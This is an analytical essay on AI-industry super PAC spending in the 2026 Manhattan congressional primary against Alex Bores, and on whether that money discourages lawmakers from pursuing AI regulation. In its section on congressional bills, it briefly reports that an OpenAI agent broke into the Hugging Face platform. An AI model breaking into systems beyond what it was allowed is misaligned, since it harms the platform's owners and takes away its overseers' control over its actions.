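Think Big, the network's Democratic affiliate, spent nearly $120,000 on a first ad in December 2025. In late January it spent $326,000 on a second, for television and the internet, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). In the second ad, which is the one O'Farrell describes, Think Big claimed that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations" while he worked at the data company Palantir. ICE, or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, is the federal agency that carries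 out Trump's deportations. Another line, "ICE is powered by Bores's tech," played over anxious electronic music and pictures of paramilitaries in the street, according to the column *A Congressional Candidate Feared by the Tech Oligarchs*. In a later digital ad, a narrator said, "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE," NBC News reported.

This was a strong line of attack in a Manhattan primary. Most of the candidates, including Bores, wanted to abolish ICE, and Lasher had just flown to Minneapolis to join protests after federal agents killed two people there.

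Part of the attack was true. According to City & State (2026), Bores spent nearly five years at Palantir, which had a contract with ICE during that time. Bores says he never worked on that contract and refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on. He says he left in 2019 because of Palantir's work for ICE. City & State noted that the controversy over the ICE contract began well before he left. That raises a question about why he stayed so long, but it doesn't show that he built anything for the agency.

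The claim that Bores's technology powers ICE needs more evidence than an overlap in dates. An engineer who never worked on a contract could still have helped build software that the company later used for it, and Josh Vlasto, speaking for the network, asked Bores to disclose whether this had happened. Bores's campaign answered for one product, a database system whose 2018 patent names Bores. It said Palantir had used the system to read large banks' loan records for the Justice Department, not for ICE. That answer doesn't cover the rest of his work at Palantir, but Think Big made the accusation and should have had evidence for it before running the ad.

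Bores's lawyers called the ad "false and defamatory" in letters demanding that Think Big and the television stations stop running it. Think Big kept it on the air. Vlasto replied that Bores had spent years "working inside the very systems he attacks".

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, donated to the network, which left it open to the same charge of hypocrisy. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big. This is accurate, but both affiliates belong to one network with the same leaders. KEYT reported that Bores said he had quit Palantir, "choosing principle over my career and millions of dollars", while the donors had profited from the contract and were using the money to lie about him. Five current and former Palantir employees told Fast Company they thought the ads were opportunistic, and some said the ads misrepresented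 Bores's record, according to a summary of the magazine's article *A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*.

### Did the ads mention AI?

O'Farrell wrote that the ads "make little mention of A.I.", and he appears to be right. Nobody seems to have published a count of the ads that mentioned it, but the lines reporters quoted are about Palantir and deportations. Even if the December ad was entirely about AI, it cost only about 2% of the $6 million O'Farrell was describing.

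The network did talk about AI outside its ads. It announced the campaign as a fight over AI law, and Vlasto, replying to the lawyers' letter, complained that Bores wanted to "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats". People could learn from news coverage why the network opposed Bores, but a voter who saw only the ads would probably have thought the reason was immigration enforcement.

Bores's allies also avoided mentioning AI at first. Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic affiliate of Public First, answered the Palantir ads with one saying, "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat". In February, NBC News looked at both networks' early ads in other states and found that none mentioned AI, according to Ground News' *AI Industry Floods Campaigns with Ads Not About AI*.

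Bores's supporters say the network kept quiet about AI because its position is unpopular. That may be part of the reason, since 57% of voters in a March NBC poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But Public First took the popular side and still chose other subjects, so it is more likely that few voters choose a candidate based on AI. O'Farrell links to work by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

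### From $6 million a side to $27 million

O'Farrell wrote that the network had spent $6 million against Bores and that four super PACs had spent $6 million for him. Both totals soon grew, as the table shows. The March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, and the May figures come from federal filings compiled by Guardrails Alliance (2026), a pro-Bores group of unions and tech workers. The early June figures come from Transformer's tracker, and the final ones from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

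| Date in 2026 | Against Bores | For Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million | Transformer |
| May | $2.86 million | $4.16 million | Guardrails Alliance |
| Early June | $4.17 million | $5.5 million | Transformer |
| June 11 | about $6 million | about $6 million | O'Farrell |
| Mid-June | $7.6 million | over $10 million | Newsday |
| Final | $8.15 million | $19.26 million | AInauten |

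O'Farrell presented Bores as a warning to other legislators. Bores was badly outspent for the first few months, but by primary day his allies had outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and had spent about five times what his own campaign had raised by early June. More than two-thirds of the money for Bores was in addition to the $6 million cited in O'Farrell's essay.

Most of that money came from Public First. Another super PAC, Dream NYC, started with a very large gift from one Anthropic employee, and Larsen had his own, You Can Push Back. Guardrails Alliance joined in the last week or so and pledged $250,000, according to *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026). One of its founders said it wanted to give people without a billionaire's money a political home and was not trying to match Leading the Future "dollar for dollar".

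News outlets gave very different totals, partly because the spending grew quickly. On June 22, Michigan Public put the AI-backed spending on both sides at more than $15 million, and a day later Nguyen put it at $27.83 million. Outlets also counted different groups. West Side Spirit reported about $11 million in support of Bores and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* about $13 million, but both counted only Public First's side and left out Larsen and the others. Gizmodo's figure of more than $40 million covers all outside groups, including those with no connection to AI.

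The largest of those was Stand For New York, which spent about $10 million to help Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent on the race. Its only donor was Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

Many headlines loosely described the race as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI. The money attributed to OpenAI came from Greg Brockman, and the company has distanced itself from his gifts. Anthropic gave money to Public First but had barred it from spending the gift on elections.

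Democrats cast 107,890 votes in the primary. The AI groups spent $27.4 million, or about $254 per vote, and Bloomberg's $10 million brings the total to about $347 per vote. The super PACs supporting Bores spent about $512 for every vote he received, while Bloomberg spent about $238 for every vote Lasher received. Most of these people would have voted the same way without any ads, so the cost of each vote the ads changed must have been much higher.

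### Help that became a liability

Bores's rivals attacked him over his allies' spending. Fortune (2026) reported that he was the main target at a debate on June 4. Lasher said that Bores was telling voters "half the story" by mentioning the AI company spending millions to defeat him but not Anthropic and the crypto billionaire who were paying to elect him. Schlossberg told Bores that he was caught in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Leading the Future had been making much the same point. Vlasto said it had predicted "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds would spend millions on Bores.

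Schlossberg also accused Bores's side of using fake accounts. Politico then verified that at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts were posting in favor of Bores, and found evidence suggesting a connection to Larsen's super PAC, whose conduct Bores could not legally direct. The super PAC declined to comment.

O'Farrell had warned that voters might see candidates who accept AI money as beholden to the industry. In this race, Bores was the most vulnerable to that charge, even though he wanted to regulate the industry. He replied that the contest was between ideologies, not companies: "regulate the powerful and protect people, or don't." That fairly describes what Public First wants, but it is complicated to explain to voters who have just heard that two groups of AI donors are fighting over him. Lasher had $10 million in support from Bloomberg, a billionaire, but he could make the attack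 more easily because that money had nothing to do with AI.

### What the polls show

The claim that the attacks made Bores popular depends on how much support he had before they started. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. The earliest published poll of the race, which had Bores at 9%, seems to date from early February 2026, when Think Big had already run two ads. Calvin may have seen private polling, and it is quite plausible that few voters had heard of an Assembly member in the autumn of 2025, but the published polls don't measure Bores's support before the ads.

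In March the two networks sent conflicting polls to Transformer. Public First's poll showed Bores leading with 20%. Leading the Future's showed him third with 11%, behind Schlossberg at 23% and Conway at 13%, and ahead of Lasher at 6%. Comparing polls from the same firm is safer, since their methods are likely to differ less.

| Polling firm | Dates in 2026 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
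| Schoen Cooperman | early February, then late February | 9%, then 11% | 8%, then 6% | 23%, then 23% |
| GQR | about March 1, then mid-May | 11%, then 26% | 11%, then 23% | 25%, then 14% |
| Hart Research | mid-March, then early May | 19%, then 21% | 14%, then 20% | 22%, then 17% |

Bores's support rose in all three pairs of polls despite the attacks. But Lasher, whom no AI group was attacking, rose almost as much in GQR's polls and more in Hart's. Much of Bores's gain may have come from voters starting to pay attention and moving to the two experienced state legislators as Schlossberg lost support.

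In the last public poll of the whole electorate, which Emerson College Polling conducted in mid-May, Lasher had 22% and Bores had 20%, with 32% undecided. Lasher had a larger lead among likely voters aged 50 and over, 32% to 21%, in a poll that AARP (2026) commissioned around the end of May.

Lasher won with 38.9% to Bores's 34.9%, a margin of 4,303 votes. Schlossberg came third with 10.9%. Lasher had gained 17 points since the Emerson poll and Bores 15, even though Bores's allies did most of their spending between the poll and the election. Bores did best in younger neighborhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Lasher easily won the Upper West Side and did unexpectedly well on the Upper East Side, which Bores represented in the Assembly.

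### A win, a draw or a failure

NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. Some of the network's critics reluctantly agreed, and a writer at Common Dreams said its approach "may be working". In the narrowest sense this is right, because the network set out to keep Bores out of Congress and he lost.

The network didn't celebrate the result. Asked about it, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it wasn't responsible, but it might equally have decided that boasting about defeating a Democrat would hurt the Democrats it was supporting elsewhere.

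Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, judged the campaign a failure the day before the vote. She argued that Fairshake's method worked for crypto because most voters weren't paying attention to that industry, but that they are starting to care intensely about AI. The Tech Oversight Project had already predicted in November that the attacks would strengthen Bores's reputation. Liz Smith, a Democratic strategist, told Nguyen that Bores "wasn't exactly a well-known quantity" before the AI companies made him a target, and Calvin credited the backlash with bringing him within a few thousand votes of winning a seat.

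The attacks probably made Bores better known. They brought him national coverage and $19 million from donors, some of whom said they were responding to Leading the Future. But this does not mean that a backlash won him votes. Bores also had the support of the state's main labor federation and the city's teachers' union, and $19 million of favorable advertising would help most candidates, whatever prompted it.

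Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, thought that neither side got what it wanted. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future didn't stop a supporter of AI regulation from winning, and that Public First couldn't claim to have elected a champion of it. This view fits Lasher's record best. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. Before the vote, Brad Carson of Public First had said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way." Bores couldn't name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed when The New Yorker asked him for one.

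In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big A.I. companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment. He won the general election in November, so Leading the Future's $8 million at most helped replace one supporter of the RAISE Act with another.

The spending is therefore hard to explain as an attempt to get a friendlier vote in Congress. It fits better with an attempt to keep out an unusually effective opponent or, as O'Farrell believes, to warn other politicians. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

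Lasher also had many advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler and been Hochul's policy director, and both endorsed him, as did Bloomberg. He inherited much of Nadler's base on the Upper West Side. The candidates' views on Israel were a key focus of the race, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026), and voters also talked about the cost of living and how to oppose Trump. Any of these could explain a four-point margin.

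The attack ads could also have decided the race, if the Palantir ads led about 2,150 people who would have voted for Bores to switch to Lasher. That is only 2% of the voters, and the polls couldn't have detected so small a shift because their margins of error were four to six points. Bloomberg's $10 million could have decided the race in the same way. Bores might also have lost by much more if his allies had stayed out, or he might have won if neither AI network had gotten involved.

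Separating these effects would require a comparison, such as with a similar candidate in a similar district who faced the attacks without the outside support, or who had neither. Kovacevich said New York was the only race so far in which the two AI networks had fought each other, and he didn't expect another like it.

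## Whether the spending keeps lawmakers quiet about AI

O'Farrell mainly accuses Leading the Future of spending money to scare politicians it hasn't attacked out of engaging with AI regulation. He calls this "silencing debate". The Manhattan result can't show whether that has happened, because the effect would appear in what legislators propose and say, and especially in what they avoid proposing or saying.

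### How the threat could work

Deterring other legislators requires a punishment they can see, such as the $8 million campaign against Bores, and enough money left to do it again. Leading the Future still had $34 million in October, enough for about four more campaigns of that size. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, had told Axios in July that its resources were for building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". That sounds more like recruiting friends than scaring opponents, though a legislator could hear both in it.

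Four campaigns aren't many for a Congress of 535 members, but a legislator considering a strict AI bill can't tell who would be next. The risk also depends on how many others sponsor such bills. Suppose the group can afford four attacks and picks its targets at random from the sponsors. Each sponsor would have an 80% chance of being attacked if there were five of them, but only a 4% chance if there were a hundred. Every legislator who keeps quiet therefore makes speaking riskier for the rest, so silence can sustain itself. It can also end suddenly if some event makes many legislators speak at once.

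When the threat of political spending keeps lawmakers from introducing a bill, an interest group gets what it wanted without spending anything more. In the economic model in Chamon and Kaplan's *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), a group can reward a candidate for supporting it and can also threaten to fund her opponent if she doesn't. If she gives in, the group never has to fund her opponent, so its recorded donations show only part of its influence.

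Their earlier draft, *Political Threats and Patterns of Campaign Contributions* (2004), describes what happens in a close race. If one candidate opposes the group, the other can win its money by supporting it, and that money may decide the election. Each candidate is therefore safer supporting the group whatever the other does. Both end up supporting it, neither gains an advantage, and the group pays neither. This closely resembles what happened in Nevada in 2024, when Fairshake succeeded with both Senate candidates.

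The model shows that cheap threats can work, but it doesn't show that AI donors' threats have worked. In the Manhattan primary, they didn't work on Bores's main rivals, who kept supporting AI rules even though one of them might have won the network's help by opposing such rules.

A threat can deter people even if its first target wins. Bores's allies spent $19 million on his behalf, and a legislator without such allies might conclude that they could not afford to fight off an attack. Bores, however, wrote in The Nation a week before the primary that a victory would show other leaders "that the spending can be withstood". Molly White told NPR that whichever network won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". She thought this mattered more than the seat, because one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law.

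Whether the spending keeps lawmakers quiet is hard to observe. An abandoned bill usually leaves no public record, and few politicians will admit to dropping one out of fear. A legislator who is afraid to talk about AI also looks much like one who has never been interested in it.

### What lawmakers and candidates say

The strongest testimony is in the Financial Times' *Democrats fear Big Tech lobby groups as AI fight looms*, published in spring 2026. Party strategists and people close to four campaigns confirmed anonymously that leading Democratic consultants had advised candidates not to antagonize the pro-AI groups. The party's private polling showed wide support for tougher AI rules, so the consultants can't simply have been telling candidates to follow the voters.

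Alex Jacquez, head of policy at the progressive group Groundwork Collaborative and a former White House adviser, told the newspaper that there was "definitely" a chilling effect on campaigns. He said a candidate gains little from taking a position that might bring $20 million of hostile spending into the race, so it is often "easier to say nothing". Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona agreed that the money was having an effect, but his quoted remarks are about corporate money in general, and the newspaper added the words "has a chilling effect" in brackets.

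Bores went further in The Nation, writing that "Democratic leadership has already told competitive candidates to steer clear of talking about AI." He didn't say which leaders or how he knew, and he was a candidate running against the AI industry's money. The Financial Times supports part of his claim. Its sources said consultants, who don't speak for the party's leaders, had advised candidates to avoid provoking the industry. That is weaker than advice to avoid the subject, because a candidate could follow it and still talk about electricity bills.

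NOTUS's *Progressives Bet AI Anxiety Will Win Them Elections* reported that Representative Pramila Jayapal, a progressive Democrat from Washington State, thinks outside spending keeps many Democrats from emphasizing AI regulation. Brad Carson built Public First partly on the same belief. He told NOTUS in *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* that he wanted candidates to know they could engage with AI policy without fearing "that the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep."

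These people all have some reason to blame the money. Progressives campaign against it, and Carson raises funds to counter it. The consultants' advice is better evidence because the campaigns gained nothing by confirming it anonymously. But it shows what advisers feared, and candidates don't always follow advice. Alyssa Cass, a consultant to Bores, accepted that the fear existed but thought it was mistaken, calling it "a culture of fear that is divorced from the reality on the ground". Even if she is right, the spending can still deter politicians who believe the threat.

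### Donations, access and votes

Research on donors gives a better idea of how money affects legislators' offices, though none of it is about AI. Kalla and Broockman reported the first randomized field experiment on the subject in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organization emailed 191 congressional offices, asking them to meet some of its members who lived in the district and had given to campaigns. The emails to some offices, chosen at random, described these people as donors, while the emails to the others called them only "local constituents". Because nothing else differed, any gap between the two groups of offices had to come from the word "donors" or from chance.

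Mic's *A New Experiment Reveals Who Your Congressman Is Really Working For* reported that 12.5% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when the email mentioned donors, compared with 2.4% when it didn't. This fivefold difference is based on few meetings, as the percentages would fit eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127. However, ThinkProgress reported that statistical tests showed the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

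The offices didn't know who the donors were or how much they had given. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman noted that none of the donors mentioned "huge super PAC gifts", and suggested that big donors would get a hearing far more easily. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. It also didn't test why the offices preferred donors. They may have hoped for money, or expected donors to be better informed or more likely to vote.

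The experiment partly supports Jacquez's account, because officials changed their behavior over money that nobody had offered them. But it measured access, and a legislator can meet a donor and then vote against what the donor wants. Political scientists have long disagreed about how much donors get beyond meetings. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) sets out the skeptical view that donors gain little leverage, since a single contribution is only loosely connected to an election result or a legislator's decision. Chamon and Kaplan would reply that counting contributions leaves out the effect of threats.

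Crypto is the closest precedent, and Democrats' votes on it shifted less than the industry's reputation would suggest. NOTUS notes that Fairshake supported Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, two Democrats who won Senate seats in 2024, and that both later voted for a landmark crypto law. Fairshake may have picked them because they already agreed with it. House votes allow a rough comparison over time. In May 2024, 71 Democrats voted for the industry's preferred bill on regulating crypto markets. In July 2025, after Fairshake's success in the elections, 78 voted for a similar bill. If fear of Fairshake had become widespread among Democrats, the number would probably have risen by more. But the bills weren't identical, and Fairshake had already spent $10 million against Katie Porter before the first vote, so some of the 71 may already have been nervous.

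### AI bills and laws since August 2025

State legislatures offer the best comparison of this kind for AI. Most finish by July, so their 2025 sessions were largely over when Leading the Future launched that August, and their 2026 sessions took place while it was active.

MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients, counted 635 state AI bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), a less established source, lists similar totals for those years and 1,561 bills in 2026 by the end of March. The best count of laws is in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* by Scott Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy.

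| State activity | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | 1,208 (whole year) | 1,561 (to the end of March) | MultiState; Intelligibberish |
| AI laws enacted by July 1 | 121 | 109 | Brennen |
| States with a new AI law by July 1 | 39 | 29 | Brennen |
| Data center laws enacted by July 1 | 27 | 28 | Brennen |

State legislators didn't stop introducing AI bills. The 2026 total may include bills carried over from 2025, which 23 states allow, and MultiState's definition of an AI bill covers everything from facial recognition to budget items that encourage AI investment. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a general silence among lawmakers.

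The fall in the number of states with new laws looks more like lawmakers holding back, but the calendar explains part of it. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could account for four of the ten missing states. Ten other states were still in session on July 1. Brennen suggests that federal pressure explains some of the decline. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to look into withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But Brennen couldn't find a pattern among the states that had held back. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, as had 69% of those under full Democratic control.

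State AI laws changed more in subject than in number. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, and both parties passed rules on health insurers' use of AI. Broad laws against discrimination by algorithms nearly disappeared, and Colorado greatly weakened the one it had passed in 2024. Only a handful of states took up bills that, like the RAISE Act, regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Connecticut adopted only one part of that approach, whistleblower protection.

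Fear of Leading the Future could explain this pattern, because legislators who were afraid of it would probably keep working on AI but move to subjects its donors care less about. a16z's own plan, for example, would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. But there are other possible causes, and the totals can't separate them. Trump's order also exempts child safety and data centers from the federal campaign against state laws, and both subjects are popular with voters.

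Illinois provides the clearest evidence that the spending does not deter lawmakers. Leading the Future named it as one of the four states where it would start work, and the network had entered congressional primaries there in March. Illinois legislators still passed SB 315, which goes further than the RAISE Act by requiring large developers to hire outside auditors every year. The governor signed it in July, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York also completed the RAISE Act while the network was attacking Bores, the act's co-author. If the attack was meant to stop such laws, it failed in the two states where legislators had the most reason to notice it.

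Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills, but Congress has passed none that sets general rules for AI developers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that hundreds of AI bills had "languished" because Republican leaders weren't interested in regulating the technology. Leading the Future can't be the only cause, since Congress wasn't regulating AI before the network existed. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and Nvidia also spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to figures from the reform group Issue One in the same NPR report. Another obstacle is that most laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

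Introducing a bill is a better test of lawmakers' fear than passing one, because any member can introduce a bill. In March 2026, five House Democrats, including Ted Lieu, a leader of the party's AI commission, introduced a bill to counter a Republican moratorium on state AI laws, according to Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). On July 21, the day OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill to create a framework for testing the most advanced models before release, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). In September, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

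Sanders has a safe seat and isn't due to face voters until 2030, so his bill is weak evidence of whether the spending frightens members in close races. The response to Jacob Coxon is better evidence. In September, Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly accused his company and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and said he was leaving the industry. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that some of the calls for new rules that followed came from lawmakers who don't often engage forcefully with AI. They spoke two months before an election, while Leading the Future had more than $30 million in the bank. LaCasse (2026), writing for a privacy professionals' association, found members of both parties proposing safety measures that month and linked this to the recent cyber incidents.

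More lawmakers have also spoken about advanced AI. By one count, 40 current members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, or the loss of control over AI by the summer of 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. Leading the Future launched between those dates, but the figures don't show whether the growth slowed afterward. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from January 2026, used an AI model to search for statements by members of Congress and found roughly 20 members who took the prospect of AGI seriously. That is a stricter test than having discussed the subject, so the two counts can't be combined to show a trend. Some members were speaking freely before the network existed. At a House hearing described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, the Democrat Jill Tokuda called artificial superintelligence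 "one of the largest existential threats that we face", and the Republican Dusty Johnson said that anyone who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention.

### Candidates who spoke anyway, and other reasons for silence

In the spring the Financial Times found only a handful of Democrats besides Bores who had put AI at the center of their campaigns. It named Scott Wiener in California, and Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan. McMorrow and El-Sayed were competing for the same Senate nomination in a state that either party can win. Under Chamon and Kaplan's model, both should have moved toward the industry, but they campaigned against it. El-Sayed proposed public ownership of AI companies, and when The New Republic asked him about the super PACs, he answered, "I'm just not afraid of them." NOTUS named other candidates, including Graham Platner, the Democrat running for the Senate in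 Maine, who wanted to restrict the use of AI for surveillance.

Republicans also faced pressure from their own president. The White House urged Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He then ran for the state Senate while denouncing the AI super PACs, and won in June. He promised to keep working on the subject, Axios reported.

These candidates show that the threat doesn't silence everyone, and O'Farrell never said it did. Even an effective threat would leave a minority who speak out because they have safe seats, strong convictions or voters who reward defiance. Judging whether the threat works requires evidence about everyone else.

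Many of the others had reasons for silence unrelated to fear. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a party split between attacking technology billionaires and courting innovative companies. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, had mostly chosen moderate, pro-business members to lead its AI commission. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) criticized the party for still having no vision for AI, but acknowledged that parties rarely write new platforms for midterms and that few voters ranked AI among their top concerns. A candidate with 30 seconds of airtime who thinks voters want to hear about rent may leave out AI without having heard of Leading the Future.

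Democrats did talk about data centers, mostly because of electricity costs. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on building them, after Governor Hochul joined forces with a progressive state senator. A moratorium restrains the AI industry much more directly than a safety report does, and fear of the industry's money didn't prevent it.

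### Ads outside New York

The network's ads elsewhere also avoided AI. The Texas Tribune found that most of the ads AI super PACs ran in Texas didn't mention it explicitly. American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, spent about $372,000 airing one that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was to his support for technology investment to "defeat China". Another ad promised that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

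As in Manhattan, the donors may have been hiding an unpopular aim, or their consultants may have used Trump simply because he wins votes in a Texas Republican primary.

Ordinary vote-seeking fits the evidence better than an effort to conceal the AI agenda. Steinmann's own website had a section on AI and promised to cut regulation, so voters could easily find out where she stood. Leading the Future also began its campaign against Bores by talking about AI policy, which a group determined to conceal its aim wouldn't have done. Its first ad warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", and it turned to immigration enforcement only afterward. The network's nonprofit arm also ran ads aimed at policymakers that talked about AI directly, calling for standards that would protect children and jobs while letting American companies win, according to Semafor's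 *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

But the two explanations overlap, because leaving AI out both helps persuade voters and suits donors who would rather voters didn't ask who was paying.

In Texas, American Mission concentrated on open seats and supported Republicans who already agreed with it. It spent about $747,000 on Gober through late February and $511,000 on Steinmann. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the groups' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits" rather than convert anyone. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center thought the money would also affect other members. They would expect the industry to spend again, so they would at least listen to it and "may be afraid of making them angry". Both can be right, because money spent to elect an ally can also show other members how much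 the industry has to spend.

The Campaign Legal Center claims that the industry's spending has "the intent and effect of drowning out" contrary voices. This differs from O'Farrell's charge, because a group can drown out its opponents by buying more airtime even if those opponents speak as much as before.

### How to tell fear from agreement

A legislator who says nothing about AI rules may be afraid of the donors or may agree with them. Fear and agreement would lead to different behavior in several situations.

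If fear of the spending keeps lawmakers quiet, members in close races or facing a dangerous primary should be quieter than members with safe seats who held similar views before August 2025. Legislators who have decided to retire should become more outspoken, since they no longer have an election to lose, while sincere supporters of the industry would have no reason to change.

If the spending frightens legislators, it should also affect some AI bills more than others. Leading the Future objects mainly to strict state laws on AI developers, so frightened legislators would avoid those and continue to work on bills about chatbots and data centers. The state laws of 2026 fit this pattern, but a fair test would compare legislators in the same state, who all faced the same pressure from Washington. The best evidence would be a draft bill that a sponsor withdrew after the attack on Bores, with emails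 or a staff member's account explaining why, but no such case has become public.

Some lawmakers called for new rules so soon after Coxon's warning that they probably hadn't been silent out of firm agreement with the industry. Some may have been afraid to speak alone, and others may have learned something that alarmed them. Reporters could find out by asking whether those lawmakers had considered AI bills earlier and what had stopped them.

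The Congress that meets in January 2027 will be another test. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the crypto super PACs' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that November's results greatly reduced that dominance. If the same is true of the AI networks, members who kept quiet in 2026 should start to sponsor strict bills, especially in competitive districts. If they kept quiet because they agreed with the industry, a bad election for its super PACs shouldn't change what they propose.

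## Whether the money won elections or turned voters away

O'Farrell predicted in June that the AI industry's political effort would fail because the industry misreads a public that distrusts rich donors and worries about AI. At that point, the two AI networks had won almost every race they had entered. By the morning after the November midterms, most of their candidates in close races had lost. Those losses fit his prediction, but all the losers were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere, so it is hard to tell whether AI money affected those results.

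### The primaries outside New York

Texas and North Carolina voted first, on March 3. Leading the Future spent $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans (Jace Yarbrough, Jessica Steinmann, Chris Gober and Tom Sell), and all four won or reached a runoff, Fox News reported. It spent another $500,000 in North Carolina on Laurie Buckhout, who won her primary in a district that had just become more Republican. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, said it was "proud to back three successful candidates", meaning Steinmann, Gober and Buckhout, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

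Some of these candidates had advantages that explain their wins better than the network's ads do. Trump had endorsed Steinmann, which helps a lot in a Texas Republican primary. Shapero and Nazzaro wrote in The Hill's technology newsletter that Yarbrough became the nominee when his runoff opponent, Ryan Binkley, withdrew.

AI groups had a harder time in Illinois two weeks later. AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on the state's Democratic primaries, mostly on ads that promised to fight Trump and rarely referred to either industry (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman attempting a comeback after pleading guilty in a fraud scandal in 2013. He lost to Donna Miller, a county commissioner. Think Big also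 spent $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won in another district.

Brown reported that Public First's Democratic affiliate, Jobs and Democracy, spent about $1 million attacking Jackson. That may be a mistake, because Citation Needed's July tracker lists no spending by Public First against any Democrat. The group more likely spent the money promoting one of his opponents.

The crypto network Fairshake did worse in Illinois than either AI network. It spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the Senate nomination. It also spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had supported rules for both crypto and AI, and he won too. Brown called the two industries' spending a "lightning rod" in these races. But Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, doubted that voters had made up their minds about the donors.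 "People are wary of the technology," he said, "but they don't know what to think yet."

By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, CNBC reported. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, Jackson had lost and two had yet to run. The group had also opposed Alex Bores, who lost in Manhattan. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

The two records differ more when measured in dollars. Public First had spent $20.8 million by July, and roughly two-thirds of that ($13 million to $15 million, depending on the count) went to Bores, its only candidate who lost. Of the $24.7 million that Leading the Future had spent, only the $1.4 million spent on Jackson had clearly been wasted.

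### South Carolina and the other close races

Among close general elections, the AI industry spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina. Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, American Mission, backed the Republican, Darline Graham. So did Building the Future, a committee that the same network formed late in the campaign to help candidates who favor data centers. Sataua found that the two groups had spent $4.8 million on her by election day, including some during her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used the support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline", and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

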